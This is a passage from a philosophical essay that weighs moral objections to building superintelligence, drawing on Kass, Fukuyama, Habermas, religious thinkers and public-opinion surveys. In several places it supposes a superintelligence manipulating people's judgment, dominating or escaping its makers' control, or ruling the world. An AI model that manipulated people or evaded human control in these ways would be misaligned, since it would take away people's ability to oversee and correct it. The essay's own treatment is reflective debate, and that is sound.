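Suppose 20 of 100 new practices are wrong, and people recoil from 18 of the wrong ones and 24 of the 80 innocent ones. Of the 42 practices that repel them, 18 are wrong, so such a practice has a 43% chance of being wrong, up from 20%. If they recoil from 48 of the innocent ones instead, the chance is only 27%. If they recoil from 72, it stays at 20%, and their revulsion is no evidence that a practice is wrong.

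So Kass can be right that repugnance is evidence but wrong about the burden of proof. In the first example, the practice has a 43% chance of being seriously wrong, so it is still more likely to be innocent. That chance is a good reason to look closely before going ahead, but we also have to consider what we would lose by refusing. Banning cloning deprived a few people of one way to have a child. We could lose far more by forgoing a safe superintelligence, so we should want better evidence before refusing to build one.

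A large number of people who feel the same way may also add less evidence than it seems to. A thousand people recoiling from something independently is impressive evidence, but if they all recoil because they saw the same film, their reactions are closer to one person's. And once somebody has found the reason behind a feeling, we shouldn't count the feeling as separate evidence.

### The record of past revulsion

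Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Many of those who disapproved in 1958 felt something like the repugnance Kass describes, and they were wrong.

IVF is a closer comparison. In the title of a 1971 article, Kass asked whether IVF babies were "unethical experiments on the unborn", and a year later he argued that making "babies without sex" would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said test-tube babies were against God's will. In 1978, the year the first IVF baby was born, more than half of Americans told Gallup they would use IVF if they couldn't otherwise have children. More than one American baby in a hundred now comes from assisted reproduction.

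By 1998 Kass had drawn the line at cloning instead, though he still described IVF as the start of turning procreation into manufacture. He answers people who point to changing opinion by quoting Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who says that "man gets used to everything", and suggesting that we have stopped noticing. In his view, each step makes the next one seem normal. He was right about some of the next steps, since companies now offer to rank embryos by their predicted height and intelligence.

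We can partly settle this by asking what changed people's minds. People saw that children born through IVF were healthy and loved by their parents, which was a good reason to stop worrying. If people had changed their minds only because newspapers stopped covering the subject, their acceptance would show very little.

Repugnance's record as a moral guide is also harder to judge than it looks. We remember the revulsions that people gave up, such as revulsion at interracial marriage, and overlook those that nearly everyone still feels, such as revulsion at cannibalism. But we count the lasting ones as successes largely because we still feel them. Revulsion can also be absent when it should be present, as when crowds took their children to public hangings.

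The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues more generally against trusting disgust in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She thinks disgust expresses our discomfort at being animals who leak, decay and die, and that people relieve this discomfort by projecting it onto others. Antisemites described Jews as vermin, and upper-caste Hindus refused to touch people who cleaned latrines. She would rather base law on indignation, because an indignant person can point to a harm that others can recognise.

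Nussbaum is right that disgust has an especially bad record when people direct it at other groups. But her explanation doesn't fit machines well, because computers don't bleed or rot. If revulsion at artificial minds is unreliable, it must be for some other reason.

### Disgust in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether disgust distorts moral judgement. In a typical experiment, some people judge a story about wrongdoing while sitting at a filthy desk or after drinking something bitter, and others judge it in pleasant surroundings. If the first group judges more harshly, a feeling unrelated to the story has changed their verdict.

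Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies, published and unpublished, in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). They found a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time. Disgusting tastes and smells had the largest effects. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the average fell to −0.01, effectively zero. They added that even 0.11 is best read as an upper bound because many of the experiments had flaws. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, Brent Donnellan, Charles Ebersole and others then tested 1,412 more people and found no direct effect.

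This helps Kass a little, because if a bad smell could easily make people condemn an innocent act, we would have a reason to distrust their condemnation of cloning. But the experiments don't show that revulsion is reliable, because they concern disgust at something irrelevant, whereas Kass's repugnance is a response to the act itself. Mancini (2025) also points out in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* that psychologists still disagree about whether people who call a betrayal "disgusting" feel real disgust or are using a figure of speech.

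Studies of personality are less helpful to Kass. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found that those who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements. The correlation was a modest 0.23, so disgust sensitivity is associated with about 5% of the variation in severity. This suggests that a person's revulsion at a new technology depends partly on their own sensitivity to disgust.

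### How many people think it is wrong to create AI

Most opposition to AI is about danger and control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted people to keep control of it. Most of these people share Dev's reason for opposing the dam. To find people like those Kass describes, a pollster has to ask about AI that brings benefits.

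Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025. The table gives the share who at least somewhat agreed or disagreed with each statement. The rest chose neither.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create AI | 26.5% | 49.5% |
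| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 46.2% |
| Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| Using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 18.9% |
| It will make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not | 64.4% | 18.6% |
| It will let us control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 39.7% | 32.0% |

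About a quarter of Americans said creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, although half of that group agreed only "somewhat". At least a third of the whole sample thought AI would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, but didn't say creating it was wrong. Either they had decided the benefits were worth it, or they meant less by "never" than Kass would.

Eom and colleagues told people that AI includes self-driving cars and apps that recommend films, and did not ask about superintelligence. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults about "superhuman AI", defined much as Bostrom defines superintelligence. Thirty percent said that developers should never build it. Another 34% said that developers should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's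 *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

Some of the 30% may object even to a safe superintelligence, since they didn't choose an option that was conditional on safety. Others may doubt that anyone could ever confirm its safety. The pollsters had also told all respondents that critics warn of "extreme risks", and two-thirds rated human extinction a good reason not to build it. So 30% probably overestimates how many people would reject superintelligence whatever the benefits.

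People's answers to such questions also change with the wording. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71% supported regulation to slow AI down, yet 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. The figures total 108%, so some people must have been agreeing with whatever they were asked.

Better evidence comes from asking people whether anything would change their minds. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% were opposed, and most opponents said they would stay opposed whatever the consequences. Up to 573 days later, the researchers gave some of the same participants a task that AI could help with. Those who had moralised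 AI more strongly used it less, even though it would have benefited them.

Most of these opponents gave practical justifications, such as usefulness, even though they had said that consequences wouldn't change their minds. Kass would expect this, since he thinks people often can't state the real reason for their revulsion. A critic could reply that there is no real reason and that people use whatever argument comes to mind first. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether this one is.

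Firm objections to automation seem to concentrate on particular jobs. The economics blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) describes a study in which Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to Search Engine Journal, people supported fully automating about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply. For about 12%, including clergy, childcare workers and athletes, they strongly objected however good the AI was.

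### What people recoil from

A superintelligence might repel people because someone made it, it outranks them, or it imitates them. Kass's arguments apply differently to each reason.

Kass objects that cloning turns a human being into a manufactured product. Building a superintelligence doesn't do this to anybody, unless people use it to design their children. The objection might also apply if the machine had a mind that its makers could wrong. Some people seem uneasy about making minds. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public leaned very slightly towards saying that developers should never build AI with experiences of its own, averaging 0.20 on a scale where zero is neutral. AI researchers leaned clearly the other way, at −0.70. The researchers may understand the technology better, but they also have a professional interest in building AI.

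Kass's complaint about despotism is that makers dominate what they make, but most people who fear superintelligence worry about the opposite, that it will dominate its makers. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 17% said developers should never build AI that matches human experts, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI. People seem to mind being outranked, though the greater danger of superhuman AI could also explain the difference. They can give reasons for this unease, since they want to run their own lives and fear someone stronger, and that makes it respectable by Midgley's standard. But the worry is about who is in charge, so it would shrink if people kept control.

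People may be most repelled by imitation. In the table, the statement about telling humans from non-humans won the most agreement, much more than the one about controlling nature, which is closer to Sandel's worry about mastery. Similarly, in the 2023 survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, but 72% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids, which need not be intelligent. *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI and found that perceived dishonesty and unnaturalness helped predict whether people accepted a use, along with risk, benefit and accountability.

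A law forbidding machines to pose as people could deal with much of this. A superintelligence that designed vaccines and reported its results in tables would not be imitating anyone.

### Whether these feelings carry information about machines

Landy and Piazza note in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* that disgust most likely evolved to stop us eating poison and catching diseases. Our horror of incest probably has a similar history, since inbreeding harmed our ancestors' children. In these cases the feeling responded to a real danger, and people whose feelings were badly wrong left fewer descendants. Our ancestors never met a mind that was much cleverer than any human and had no body, so whatever we feel about one comes from our dealings with strangers, tyrants, corpses and liars.

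Borrowed feelings can still be useful. Someone who has never seen a crocodile is right to fear one. If a superintelligence really resembled a tyrant, our feelings about tyrants would be informative, and we could say where the resemblance lay. But a superficial resemblance can mislead us. A harmless robot with a waxy face may disturb people more than a dangerous program with a pleasant voice.

Repugnance can fade, which is a problem for anyone who trusts it as evidence. Kass wrote that souls who have "forgotten how to shudder" are shallow, and he assumed that forgetting takes a generation or so. A superintelligence that understood people well enough to charm them might put everybody at ease within weeks. Public acceptance of it would then be much weaker evidence than public acceptance of IVF, because the superintelligence would have influenced people's judgment. Someone who takes moral feelings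 seriously therefore has a reason to consult those feelings before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Even a reliable feeling of repugnance would show only that an act is wrong, not that it makes things worse. Ben thought the dam was wrong but admitted that it would make things better. One of Kass's own examples is eating human flesh. A shipwrecked sailor may be right to refuse to eat a dead companion, even if he starves as a result.

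## Fukuyama and Habermas: human nature as the basis of equal rights

Kass thought people could be right to recoil from a technology before they knew why. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who served with him on the President's Council on Bioethics, tried to specify what biotechnology endangered. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that people have equal rights because they share a common nature, so changing human nature puts those rights at risk. A superintelligence might threaten equality without changing human nature.

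### Rights and Factor X

Fukuyama starts with Thomas Jefferson, who wrote near the end of his life that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others "booted and spurred to ride them". Fukuyama treats this as a factual claim. In 1776, white men who owned property generally believed that black people and women lacked the intelligence or character to share in government. They were wrong, and societies extended political rights as more people came to see this. Fukuyama fears that genetic engineering could make such a belief true. If rich parents bought better genes for their children, some people might really be born more fit to rule than others.

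Fukuyama uses the term Factor X for the human quality that entitles everyone to basic respect. According to a review in The Christian Century, it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama thinks such traits, including the bad ones, depend on one another. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) says that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either, so nobody can alter one trait and predict the effect on the rest.

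When Fukuyama presented the book in 2002, a listener pointed out that people already differ greatly in inborn ability. He answered that these differences don't sort people into recognisable groups and that they fade over the generations, so that a tycoon's son has about an even chance of being a good-for-nothing.

The magazine Reason objected that political equality has never rested on biology. Slavery and tyranny were common when nobody had enhancements, and liberal law already treats brilliant and stupid people alike. This is a good objection to the idea that rights depend on similar abilities. Even if a careful study found that people from one valley reasoned less well than everyone else, we shouldn't take away their votes. Fukuyama seems to agree, because he wrote in 2004 that our common essence matters far more than differences in intelligence. But if he is right, people with better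 genes wouldn't deserve more rights either.

Fukuyama's argument is stronger as a prediction about what people would come to believe. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that medieval aristocrats were taller and better developed than the poor because they ate better, and that this visible difference made people more willing to accept different political classes. Large inborn differences could mislead people in the same way.

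None of this applies directly to superintelligence. Fukuyama defines human nature as the traits typical of our species that come from genes, and building a machine changes nobody's genes, so people would be as alike as before. But a few of them might own the machine, and then Fukuyama's answer to his listener would no longer be reassuring. Talent fades from one generation to the next, but an untalented heir could inherit a superintelligence and keep the family's full advantage. One family could stay in power for centuries without genetic engineering. This is a strong reason to care who controls a superintelligence, and a reason against building one if nobody can find a way to share that control.

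### Habermas on people designed by others

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also thought that genetic design threatened equality, but he did not base this on a list of human traits. In *What is Bioconservatism?*, Suuronen (2024) traces his argument in *The Future of Human Nature* back to Hannah Arendt. Habermas starts from the fact that people in modern societies disagree about how to live. They can still live together under common moral rules because they regard one another as equals and as, in his phrase, the "undivided authors" of their own lives.

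Suppose a father wants his daughter to be a pianist. If he makes her practise every day, she can refuse when she is fifteen and tell him he was wrong, and he may come to agree. If he chose her genes for the purpose before she was born, she can still refuse to play, but she never had a chance to object to the choice itself. The two can also never change places. Habermas thinks no earlier relationship between people was like this, and that such a relationship would damage our ability to treat one another as equals. He allows genetic treatment for serious diseases, because we can assume the child would have agreed to it.

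Bostrom, like Sandel, replies to Habermas that a child has no more choice when her genes are left to chance than when her parents choose them. He adds that she would have more choice in life if her parents made her healthier or cleverer, and notes that the psychological damage people once predicted for IVF children never happened.

This is a good answer to the worry that she would be less free. But Habermas is also concerned with her relationship with her father, and she could have plenty of options and still resent that he had planned them. Still, it is hard to see why resentment would make them unequal, since once she grows up she has the same rights against him that any adult has.

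Habermas's argument could apply to superintelligence in two ways. First, the machine might be in the daughter's position. Its developers could retrain it whenever they disliked its character, and this would seriously wrong the machine, but only if it were a person with a life of its own to live.

Second, the machine might be in the father's position. It might plan our schooling, find us jobs and spouses, and always know what to say to persuade us. A daughter can win an argument with her father, but nobody would win one with a superintelligence unless it let them. People could still ask it for reasons, but they couldn't tell a good reason from one that merely persuaded them. That would be a loss even if the machine always meant well. But people could remain equal to one another, since everyone would be in the same position towards it.

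Habermas objects to what one person does to another by designing them. He doesn't claim that undesigned lives go better, or that we should keep human nature because we already have it, which is closer to the philosopher G. A. Cohen's kind of reason. His argument therefore resembles Ben's promise to the people downstream more than Anna's claim about what the river is worth. Someone could accept it completely and still think that people would lose a great deal by never building a superintelligence.

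### Equal dignity and unequal power

In the 2005 paper, Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right of every person to basic respect, from dignity as excellence, which some people have more of than others. A superintelligence might have more dignity than any of us in the second sense, as a saint has more than a swindler, without having a greater right to basic respect.

Fukuyama worries that introducing new kinds of beings would cost some humans their moral status. Bostrom says this assumes there is only a fixed amount of moral status. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without anyone else losing theirs. He would extend it to any being that qualifies, whether "flesh or silicon". *Humanism for personhood*, from IEET, an institute sympathetic to enhancement, likewise argues for rights for every person, "ape, human,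 posthuman, or machine".

The philosopher John Rawls compared this kind of equality to the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. If being able to plan a life and act justly is enough for equal standing, people keep that standing when a more capable being arrives.

But somebody has to decide which beings get equal rights. Fukuyama told Walker that if a race of near-humans never developed beyond the level of a seven-year-old, we should protect them from suffering but could reasonably deny them the vote. A superintelligence could reason the same way about us. The best answer is that adults understand enough to govern themselves, even if somebody else understands far more. Few voters today could explain how their central bank works, and hardly anyone thinks they should lose the vote.

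Votes also differ from respect in that each person's share shrinks as more people get them. Women's suffrage roughly doubled the electorate, and men still had plenty of influence. But a machine could copy itself a billion times, and if every copy had a vote, whoever ran the most copies could decide elections. So people could recognise machines as persons with dignity and still have a good reason not to give them equal political rights.

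Moral status does not guarantee good treatment either. Bostrom argues that people with very different abilities can live together peacefully. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth, but don't. But tall people have short relatives and friends, and they disagree among themselves about almost everything. A billion copies of one superintelligence might have no such ties to us or disagreements with each other. Thomas Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because even the weakest could kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. This would not be true of us and a superintelligence.

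David Hume went further. He imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, and concluded that we ought to treat them gently but would not owe them justice. If he was right, we could claim justice from a superintelligence only if we could resist it. But his view also implies that a powerful army does no injustice to villagers who can't fight back, and that is a good reason to reject it. Without it, we would keep our rights against a superintelligence, though we might have no way to enforce them.

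Bostrom treats a being powerful enough to take over the planet as a separate problem, and says its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations. People would then be relying on the machine's good character, whereas short people can also rely on laws and the police. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could treat him differently at any moment. By the same reasoning, people would be unfree under such a machine even if it treated them well.

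Anyone who agrees with Pettit can therefore object to a superintelligence that ruled the world kindly. Bostrom's defence of equal dignity doesn't answer this, because a person could have full moral status and no say in anything. The political scientist Charles Rubin (2009), in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, thought that if ordinary humans survived at all in the future some transhumanists hope for, they would be "mere epigones and curiosities". If a superintelligence is safe because people keep control of it, the machine doesn't rule anybody, but its controllers might if there were only a few of them.

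### Fukuyama's view of AI

In 2002 Fukuyama said that information technology did little social harm and that governments were right to regulate it lightly. By early 2025, when he spoke to Walker, he expected general-purpose AI to have huge consequences and to develop much faster than social institutions could adapt. He refused to predict those consequences, saying it would be like asking Thomas Edison to foresee every use of electricity.

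He did tell Walker that unanticipated consequences were probably among the greatest dangers of genetic enhancement. Evolution has tested our emotional make-up over hundreds of thousands of years, and he expects trouble if people redesign it. He wasn't talking about AI, and building a superintelligence wouldn't disturb our emotions in the same way. But the machine's character wouldn't have been tested over a long period either. That is a good reason to move slowly, though it weakens as people gain experience with such machines.

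Fukuyama is sceptical that machines have feelings. Chatbots can already pass for human in many conversations, but he thinks it is ridiculous to conclude from this that they are like us inside. He suspects that his dog is conscious, and compares her emotions to those of a three- or four-year-old. He considers it an open question whether a machine could ever feel anything, and has no idea how anyone would find out. When Walker suggested that a machine might win political rights merely by convincing people that it was conscious, Fukuyama said only that it might.

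Fukuyama thinks the biggest issue is whether people will let machines make life-and-death decisions, and he suspects they will. A few months later, in an essay listed as RealClearBooks' *Delegation and Destruction* (2025), he said he had come to "better appreciate the real dangers" of AI. The page for his podcast episode, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, predicts that we will give machines too much authority.

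This is awkward for him because he usually favours delegation. He admires armies that let lieutenants make decisions and factories where any worker can stop the assembly line. He also argues that officials should have as much authority as their abilities justify, so economists at the Federal Reserve should have a lot, while airport screeners should follow simple rules. By that standard, a superintelligence should have more authority than anyone. To avoid this conclusion, Fukuyama needs to add that we should delegate only to those we can overrule or dismiss. A general can remove a lieutenant who misuses his authority, but people might not be able to remove a superintelligence.

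### Whether intelligence is what limits growth

Fukuyama's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025) disputes the prediction that superintelligent AI will raise economic growth from 2–3% a year to 10% or even 20%. He thinks that limited natural resources, politics, and the need to build real objects, watch them fail and try again hold growth back, rather than a shortage of intelligence. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that AI could soon bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama replied that we already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay for it, unions fear for their members' jobs, and in some cities armed gangs make money by reselling water.

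If Fukuyama is right, people would lose less by forgoing superintelligence, at least for a few decades. The history of smallpox supports him, since the disease was still killing people in the 1970s even though Edward Jenner had introduced his vaccine in 1796. But vaccination couldn't have ended smallpox if nobody had discovered it. Clean water is an unusually good example for Fukuyama because people already know how to provide it, whereas nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease, however willing governments might be to pay for it.

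Even if superintelligence raised growth only from 2% to 4% a year, people would be about seven times richer after a century than without it, provided resources allowed that growth to continue. Fukuyama himself expects AI to bring huge productivity gains. His argument also doesn't reduce the astronomical loss that Bostrom describes, which hardly depends on the speed of growth.

Fukuyama also assumes that a superintelligence would be bad at politics. He says it might understand the city's problems but would have no way of overcoming them, and he told Walker that political skill depends on local knowledge and lived experience. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, however, so Fukuyama is describing a weaker machine. A superintelligence that could bring the finance minister, the unions and the gangs to an agreement would provide more of the benefits he doubts, but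 its power would also give him more to fear.

His argument works better when we compare superintelligence with narrower AI. If politics and materials hold back a project, making an already capable system more intelligent may add little. If the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, as it is with Alzheimer's disease, the extra intelligence could still make a large difference.

Fukuyama has another reason to think the loss would be smaller than Bostrom says. Most of the benefit in Bostrom's timing model comes from longer lives, and Fukuyama thinks life extension would be good for each person but a disaster for society. People tend to keep the opinions they form by about thirty, so he thinks politics often changes only when one generation replaces another. He cites Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco as leaders who lasted too long. But a society could limit how long anyone holds power without letting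 people die of old age. Even if such limits didn't work very well, somebody would have to justify to old people why they should die so that younger voters could have more influence.

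## Religious humanism: hubris, creation and human limits

Fukuyama based human dignity on traits that come from our genes, but Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have more often based it on people's relationship with God, who made them and gave them work to do. Religious humanists think this gives every person great worth, and that people go wrong when they forget they are creatures. Their best-known complaint about a new technology is that its makers are "playing God". In October 2026 the theologian Vinay Samuel warned that AI had revived the ancient urge to play God, as Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* reported.

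People who accuse someone of "playing God" may mean that the person is doing what only God may do, using a power they aren't wise enough to use, or treating people as raw material. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle decided which patients with kidney failure would get a place on the city's few dialysis machines, knowing that the others would probably die. Critics could say that such decisions belong to God, or that the committee, which took churchgoing into account, wasn't wise enough to make them. The third charge doesn't fit, because the committee wasn't trying to improve the patients. It is the charge made against parents who pick an embryo for its height. They may understand the procedure well, but critics object that they are treating a child as something to improve.

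Building a safe and beneficial superintelligence would answer the charge about wisdom, because its builders would either have had enough wisdom or have succeeded without it. The other two charges could still apply.

### Doing what only God may do

In his essay "Of Suicide", David Hume attacked the idea that some acts are reserved for God. He argued that if only God may decide when a life ends, a man who ducks to avoid a falling stone interferes as much as a man who kills himself. Hume also saw nothing wrong with diverting the Nile. Anyone who accuses AI developers of usurping God's role therefore has to say which acts are reserved for God, and the obvious candidate is making a mind.

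The Jewish legends of the golem, an artificial man usually made from clay, suggest that even creating a man may be allowed. The historian Gershom Scholem traced them in "The Idea of the Golem", a chapter of *On the Kabbalah and Its Symbolism*. In the Talmud, a rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no reply and tells him to return to dust. Nobody in the story accuses Rava of blasphemy. Rava also teaches that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins prevent it.

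In a medieval legend that Scholem retells, the prophet Jeremiah and his son make a golem with the Hebrew words for "God is truth" on its forehead. The golem scrapes off one letter, which changes "truth" to "dead". It explains why with a story about a great architect who teaches two pupils his art. They set up on their own and charge less, and people stop honouring him. The golem warns that if Jeremiah and his son can make a man, everyone will say that these two are the only gods. They take the golem apart, and Jeremiah concludes that people should study such things to learn how powerful God is, but shouldn't practise them.

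Jeremiah gives up less than Joy proposed, since he keeps the knowledge and only stops building. His golem is harmless, so his objection would apply even to a safe superintelligence. But the objection depends on a prediction that people would stop honouring God. For a believer, that might be the greatest loss imaginable, and it could outweigh many cures. Whether it would happen is much less clear, since people have continued to pray in countries with advanced medicine.

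Many Protestants think nobody can usurp God's role. The Southern Baptists' Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in 2019. In its article on the future, the signatories expect AI that will "far surpass many human abilities", but deny that any advance will take God's place as the creator of life or defeat his plans. They do worry that machines will take the place of human beings. They believe God entrusted "dominion and stewardship" over the world only to humans, so nobody should use technology to usurp that role.

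On this view, people may not hand the government of the world to a superintelligence, however kindly it would rule, because the job isn't theirs to give away. This constraint rules out one use of a superintelligence but leaves people free to build one that they control.

Muslim sources also allow people to make things. In the Qur'an, Jesus shapes a bird out of clay and breathes into it, and it comes to life by God's permission. Elsewhere Satan boasts that he will lead people to alter God's creation, and Muslims have cited this verse against some changes to the body. In 1997 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many countries, resolved that cloning is not an act of creation, because only God creates. The jurists still prohibited cloning people, but permitted cloning plants and animals within the limits of religious law.

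In *The Need for a Sacred Science* (1993), the Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr argued that people are both God's servants and his deputies on earth, and that they become dangerous when they keep the deputy's power but forget that they are servants. He was writing about the environment, but his argument also applies to superintelligence if its builders answer to nobody. He doesn't object to power used in obedience to God.

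### Power without enough wisdom

The Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey wrote in *Fabricated Man* (1970), a book about genetic control, that "men ought not to play God before they learn to be men", and added that once they had learned to be men, they would not play God. The first remark resembles Joy's wish that humanity had gained more wisdom before it gained so much power, and it leaves open the possibility that people could go ahead one day. The second rules this out, but Ramsey doesn't explain there why wise people would always refuse. If "playing God" just means abusing power over others, wise people will avoid it by definition, but they might still build a superintelligence for some better purpose.

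Another golem legend is about losing control. Rabbi Elijah of Chelm, in Poland, makes a golem that grows bigger every day. He can switch it off by rubbing out a letter on its forehead, but he waits until it is so tall that he can no longer reach. He orders it to take off his boots, and when it bends down he rubs out the letter. The clay collapses on him and kills him.

Norbert Wiener, whose theory of purposeful machines Jonas criticised, compared the machine to the Prague golem in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He was particularly worried by machines that do exactly as we ask. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. A machine could carry out a request just as literally, so its users would have to know what they really wanted before they switched it on. Many AI safety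 researchers now work on this problem. Wiener didn't think the danger made the machines impious, but he wanted people to work out which jobs belong to them and which to computers.

Scholem took a similar attitude. When the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel, finished a new computer in 1965, he suggested naming it Golem Aleph. At the dedication he told the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

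### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a letter of official Catholic teaching, to AI. He published *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") in May 2026 and launched it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. It is the most important religious text on AI so far because the pope has authority over more than a billion Catholics.

Leo contrasts two building projects in the Bible. At Babel, people try to make a name for themselves by building a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their ruined walls together, many working on the stretch opposite their own house. The Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development explains the contrast as a choice between letting technology and progress guide civilisation and using them to serve human dignity.

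Leo cares about the purpose of building and who takes part. He can't be objecting to building as such, because the people of both Babel and Jerusalem are building. By this standard, a few companies racing to build superintelligence look like Babel, but a public project to build one for the sick might look more like Jerusalem.

The encyclical does not discuss superintelligence or call for a ban on it. Leo asks people to slow AI down, which would only delay its development. He also wants to "disarm" AI, which he distinguishes from rejecting technology, and he describes innovation as a way of sharing in God's work of creation.

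Commentators disagree about how much Leo's words imply. At the launch, Leo said that AI, like nuclear energy, "must be at the service of all". Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, takes this as direct support for international efforts to make advanced AI safe and put it under shared democratic control. He also cites Leo's warning that scientists who ignore the moral side of their work may unintentionally cause grave harm. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* calls the encyclical's language soft and criticizes Leo for requesting a new ethical and political framework without supplying one. Levin is right that Leo's principles apply to superintelligence, but Leo did not explain how to apply them.

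Leo has since been blunter about the danger. In September 2026, after Donald Trump called fears of AI going rogue a hoax, reporters on the papal plane asked Leo about catastrophic risks. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that Leo wanted people to take the experts' concerns seriously. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said, though he added that he wasn't in panic mode and slept at night. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) reports that he also criticised technology executives who want no guardrails. He asked political leaders and AI companies to talk, and again didn't propose a ban.

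Leo's argument about human limits matters more for the question of loss. He claims, against transhumanism, that people flourish through their limits rather than by escaping them. A man who cares for his wife through a long illness may become more patient and loving. But he would still cure her if he could, and the Catholic Church runs thousands of hospitals. So some limits are worth removing even when they bring out the best in people.

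The argument is stronger when the limit is part of something good. We need other people to teach, advise and comfort us, and much of family life and friendship grows out of this need. A superintelligence that was always available, never impatient and better at each of these things might leave people with little practical need for one another. That would be a serious loss, and it could happen even if the machine were perfectly safe. But people also enjoy company they don't need, as retired couples do. Leo also doesn't claim that such losses would outweigh curing most diseases.

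A contributor to The Immanent Frame, an online forum about religion, thinks Leo should have offered a deeper account of being human than one based on embracing our imperfections. Leo points out that AI can imitate language and analysis but lacks a person's relationships and spiritual outlook. The same contributor reports that the conservative writer Yuval Levin found this description too narrow and dismissive to capture how much AI could change the world. A superintelligence could transform the world whether or not it had a spiritual life, so Leo's description is little help in judging how much is at stake.

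### How *Antiqua et Nova* compares

In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI. The note describes superintelligence as something that some people hope for and others fear could eclipse the human person. It says these theoretical risks deserve attention, but that malicious people misusing AI are a more pressing danger.

The note also objected to the word "intelligence". It argued that human intelligence includes a body, friendships, and a desire for truth and for God, while a machine's intelligence is only the ability to do tasks. People who treat the two as the same may start to value others by the work they can do. The note also warned of idolatry, arguing that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping themselves, since they had made it.

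Neither text calls for a ban. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, wrote in Transformer that nobody should permit the development of superintelligence "without sufficient oversight", and signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. Catholics can therefore support a conditional ban in good conscience, but their Church hasn't told them to.

### C. S. Lewis on power over later generations

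*The Abolition of Man* (1943), by the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis, is the classic statement of the complaint that people are becoming raw material. In an article on the book, Armstrong places Lewis in a movement of Christian humanists that included the poets T. S. Eliot and W. H. Auden.

Lewis begins with what people call the conquest of nature. Someone who owns an aeroplane can fly, but he can also stop others from using it or drop bombs on them. Lewisiana's *C. S. Lewis*, a summary of the book, quotes his remark that "each new power won by man is a power over man as well". He concludes that humanity's power over nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

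Lewis then considers generations instead of individuals. Parents shape their children, but the children rebel, which limits what any generation can do to the next. If one generation learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, later people might have better machines, but the earlier generation would have decided what they wanted to do with them. Lewis concludes that these descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, and that even in the generation with the power, only a small minority, whom he calls the Conditioners, would hold it.

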